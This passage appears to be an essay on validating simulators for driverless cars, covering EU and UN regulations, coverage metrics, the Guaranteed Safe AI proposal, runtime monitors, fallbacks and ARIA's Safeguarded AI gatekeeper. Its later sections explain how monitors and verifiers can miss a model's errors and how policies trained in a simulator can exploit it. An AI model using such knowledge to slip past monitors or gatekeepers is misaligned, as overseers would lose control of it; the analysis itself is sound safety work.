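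Verification checks that the software correctly computes its equations, and validation checks that the equations describe reality. Suppose a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance is speed²/16, but a simulator calculates the distance by multiplying the speed by 0.625 seconds. The simulator can pass every verification test because it multiplies correctly. It also passes validation at 10 metres per second, where both formulas give 6.25 metres. At 20 metres per second, however, the car needs 25 metres and the simulator predicts 12.5, so the simulator's envelope, the range of speeds at which it can be relied on, should include only 10 metres per second.

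The regulation seems intended to achieve more than that. It requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs "in the same manner" outside them, but prescribes no test of whether the simulator does. The manufacturer chooses the scenarios and the threshold for agreement with reality, and has to justify that threshold. The rules don't require the validation data to differ from the data used to calibrate the simulator, though the manufacturer has to document both, so an attentive official could notice any overlap.

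The approval authority must assess this documentation. It may also carry out physical tests of the complete simulator, but it doesn't have to. It is not allowed to replace the manufacturer's judgement of its simulation team's expertise with its own.

A manufacturer can also validate parts of the simulator separately, such as the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings. Separate validation makes sense for a tyre model but is much less convincing for simulated traffic, because Schofield and colleagues found their yellow-light collision only by letting the controlled car and the traffic model interact.

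The vehicle regulation treats uncertainty better than one might expect. It covers errors in the model's structure as well as in its numerical values, and suggests comparing different modelling approaches. In nuPlan, for example, the same human path scored very differently depending on which version of traffic surrounded it. The comparison is less useful if both models were trained on the same recordings, since their results may match because both are missing the same events.

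Changes to the simulator are harder to manage when it is a learned model. The regulation allows a manufacturer to reuse results from earlier assessments but doesn't specify which changes require new validation. An engineer who corrects the brakes in a conventional simulator can usually tell which results to check again. Retraining a video model can change its predictions in any scene, including those nobody meant to alter.

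### Hazards, optimisers and outcomes

The regulation sets fairly demanding physical tests for known hazards. They include vehicles that cut in, both when the car can avoid a collision and when it can't, and obstacles that appear only after the vehicle in front swerves away. They also include a blocked lane, several obstacles in a row and, in car parks, a pedestrian who is hidden at first. The authority runs these tests where they are relevant to the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the manufacturer says it can drive.

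But the list is public, so a developer can prepare for what is on it. The valet parking rules deal with this better because the authority sets the criteria for passing and can demand extra scenarios from within the ODD. Those scenarios serve as held-out conditions if the developer hasn't seen them.

The regulation comes closest to addressing optimisation pressure in its verification rules, which require the manufacturer to explore the simulator's inputs widely enough to find combinations that make it unstable or unrealistic. This kind of sweep can miss a lot. With ten inputs and ten values for each, a million runs would cover only 0.01% of the ten billion combinations. A policy that trains in the simulator searches much more selectively, yet the credibility rules don't require the manufacturer to say whether the driving software trained in the same simulator that tests it. I would put that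 question near the top of the form, if only because it is easy to answer.

Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must report serious collisions without delay and submit a yearly report showing that the cars' performance is consistent with the safety assessed before approval. The yearly report is a good requirement because it compares a prediction with an outcome, much as the exploitability gap does.

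Unfortunately, the manufacturer also supplies the outcome data. The list of reportable events covers safety-critical occurrences "known to the manufacturer", which would leave out an illegal pass of a school bus that only the bus's camera recorded. Authorities can request the supporting data, and the manufacturer should tell them about any pre-processing. This helps them detect selective reporting and misclassified events, but not a collision that the car's sensors missed.

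### The United Nations regulations

The UN's vehicle forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on 24 June 2026, along with a corresponding UN Regulation, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The global regulation doesn't automatically become national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries such as the United States are expected to start incorporating all or part of it, and must give their reasons if they decide they can't.

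The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to an agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of the notification.

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their testing tools, including virtual ones, meet "strict credibility criteria". They also need audited safety management, continuous monitoring after deployment and a system that stores safety data on the car. The car must meet the standard of a competent human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft global regulation, describes how the draft relies on safety assurance instead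 of explicit performance figures. A manufacturer therefore makes a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, and an assessor decides whether it is good enough.

The most detailed account of how Regulation No. 185 treats testing is *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, a company with a commercial interest in the subject. It quotes provisions that require the manufacturer to cover normal, critical and failure situations, including conditions at the edge of the ODD and beyond it. The manufacturer must also state how it measures coverage and what level it aims for, and the assessor considers the simulated, track and road tests together. Foretellix concludes that miles driven are not evidence. This slightly overstates the case, but Kalra and Paddock's calculation helps explain why a regulator would ask for something else.

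Coverage measures only the conditions that the tester chose to list. Suppose a manufacturer divides driving into five kinds of weather, four kinds of road and three levels of traffic, and tests all 60 combinations. Its coverage is 100%, even if no test contains standing water, because water depth wasn't on the list. Coverage also doesn't establish that the simulator is right about the combinations it contains, since a tester using model B could cover every possible obstacle without discovering that brakes are useful.

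The rules on rare hazards are therefore broad, but the manufacturer still chooses most of the tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an April proposal from SAE, an engineering standards body, would let an assessor identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence, request tests of them and vary the conditions of existing tests. The manufacturer would agree on a protocol with the assessor, so it would know about the new tests in advance, but it would not have chosen them. A second proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes confirmatory testing as a check on the accuracy of the manufacturer's results. Both were suggestions to the drafters, and the first would allow an assessor to request tests but not require it.

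None of the provisions that Foretellix quotes requires a test of policies optimised inside the simulator. They mention exploring the range of scenario parameters, which could include an adversarial search if the manufacturer chose to run one. On outcomes, Sidley reports that the draft global regulation protects the stored data against manipulation, which makes the record harder to alter later, although the car still produces it.

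Much will depend on how assessors interpret words such as "reasonable" coverage. A guidance document is supposed to help. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption, about two months after Regulation No. 185 could take effect. Regulators are also considering virtual tests for other vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, the points still to be settled at a workshop in May included safety margins and levels of credibility.

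### Guaranteed Safe AI

Under both sets of rules, people decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to base more of that decision on proof. Their design has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
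- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

The proposal grades world models by the assurance they offer.

| Grade | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system |
| 1 | A learned simulator that works as a black box |
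| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models written by humans |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | No particular model, because the guarantee covers all possible worlds |

The video simulators for robots and cars would be at grade 1. The equations of the UVA/Padova glucose simulator are closer to grade 3, since experts wrote them and the US regulator accepted them in place of animal trials. Even so, the 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia. People can audit a model's assumptions and all agree on one that turns out to be false.

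A proof about a model does not show that the model is correct, and the driver who always brakes provides the simplest example. Suppose the specification allows at most 2% of encounters with an obstacle to end in a collision. In model B, 1% do, whatever the car does. A car that never brakes therefore meets the specification in model B, and the verifier is right to accept the proof. On a real road where model A is correct, that car collides in 90% of encounters.

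The verifier has proved only that if the world behaves like model B, the collision rate is at most 2%. A more careful verifier would prove the same conditional result. Dalrymple and colleagues state clearly that their guarantee is relative to the world model, so this condition is a reason to examine the model closely rather than a mistake in their framework.

We can put a number on how much the model matters. Let ε be the proven bound on the probability of harm, and let q be the probability that the model is wrong in a way that could invalidate the bound. Then

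probability of harm ≤ (1 − q) × ε + q.

With ε at one in a million and q at 1%, the bound is about 1%. A better proof that reduces ε to one in a billion still leaves the bound at about 1%. Reducing q to 0.1% lowers the bound to about 0.1%, but that requires evidence about the world, which held-out interventions and the other tests provide.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that proofs will give strong guarantees about most of the dangers people worry about. Formal verification works well for software because a program, unlike a human body or a city, is already a set of symbols with exact rules. Even someone who knew all the rules governing a physical system would need to know its starting state in enough detail, and nobody can measure most physical systems that precisely.

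A flooded road illustrates both difficulties. The physics of floating is well understood, so a grade 4 model might well get it right, but it would still need the depth of the water, the shape of the road beneath it and the weight of the car. Other drivers add to the difficulty, because physics alone is not enough to predict whether a driver behind the car will brake, and drivers may change their habits as they get used to robotaxis.

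I find this argument against guarantees convincing for a car driving in any city or an AI system operating freely in an economy, but less so for smaller problems, where defenders of the approach have three replies.

The first is to use a set of models instead of a single one, and to accept a policy only if

probability of harm under the policy ≤ ε in every model in the set.

Models A and B fit the driver's recordings equally well, so a cautious engineer keeps both. Braking passes because both models predict a 1% chance of collision, while not braking fails because model A predicts 90%. The guarantee holds as long as the real risk is no higher than the highest risk any model in the set predicts, and the engineer doesn't need to know which model is correct.

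The drawback is that the car can't improve on the driver. If B is true, the car will keep braking unnecessarily until a trial justifies removing A from the set. A set that is too large is also useless. If it includes a model in which the brakes have failed, both actions may be ruled out.

Another reply is to restrict the system to conditions that people can model. Suppose a shuttle runs on a closed route at 10 metres per second, detects obstacles 20 metres ahead and takes half a second to react. If it can brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, it needs at most

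0.5 × 10 + 10²/(2 × 4) = 17.5 metres.

This covers every better road surface, without anyone having to measure the surface exactly. It doesn't cover ice, on which the shuttle might brake at only 1 metre per second squared and need 55 metres to stop, or a child who steps out 10 metres ahead. The designer can lower the speed, fence the route, or state that the guarantee excludes the child. I think stating the exclusion is one of the method's better features, because a learned simulator can leave out the same case without anyone noticing.

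European regulators have followed a similar logic without the proofs. Their scheme for driverless vehicles limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. The Commission chose to lift that limit first for valet parking, in which cars may drive themselves at no more than 30 kilometres per hour in a parking area.

### Monitoring and fallbacks

The last reply is to accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and to catch its errors in time. A runtime monitor checks whether the model's assumptions still hold while the system is running. If they don't, a simpler fallback takes over.

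The shuttle could test its grip by braking hard on an empty stretch of the route. If it decelerates at only 2 metres per second squared, it can slow to 8 metres per second, at which it again stops within 20 metres (0.5 × 8 + 8²/4). This preserves the guarantee without anyone having to predict the weather, but the guarantee would no longer hold if the next patch of road were icier than the one tested.

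A monitor that only compares predictions with outcomes can miss the most dangerous errors. While a car with model B still brakes for every obstacle, the predicted and observed collision rates are both 1%. The alarm can sound only after the car has stopped braking and hit something. The monitor therefore also needs to check, before the car acts, whether the data cover the action the planner proposes.

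An insulin controller needs far more warning than a shuttle that can slow down within seconds, but a more sensitive monitor also raises more false alarms. A monitor that checks once a second, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per check, will interrupt the shuttle three to four times an hour on average.

The fallback also relies on a model of the situation, even if a simple one. Pulling over was meant to be the safe response in both the Cruise crash and the flooded Atlanta car park, but it made things worse each time. The EU regulation rightly requires manufacturers to report failures to reach a safe state, but a developer should also test the fallback under the same conditions that trigger it, because testing it on a dry, empty road would miss both failures.

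### The Safeguarded AI programme

The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to try these ideas in practice. Dalrymple designed the programme, which had a planned budget of £59 million. The plan combined mathematical tools for writing world models and specifications, machine learning to help people use them, and trials in fairly narrow fields such as electricity grids and supply chains. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only when the verifier had approved the action, and a backup controller would take over if the system left the conditions the world model covered.

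An electricity grid is a reasonable place to start, because engineers understand much of the physics and already measure a great deal. It would also allow a direct test of the world model. Suppose the verifier certifies that the grid will leave its safe range in at most one hour in 1,000. Over 10,000 hours, we should expect no more than ten such hours on average. If meters that the controller doesn't use record 40, chance is a very poor explanation, and the engineers should look for what is missing from the model.
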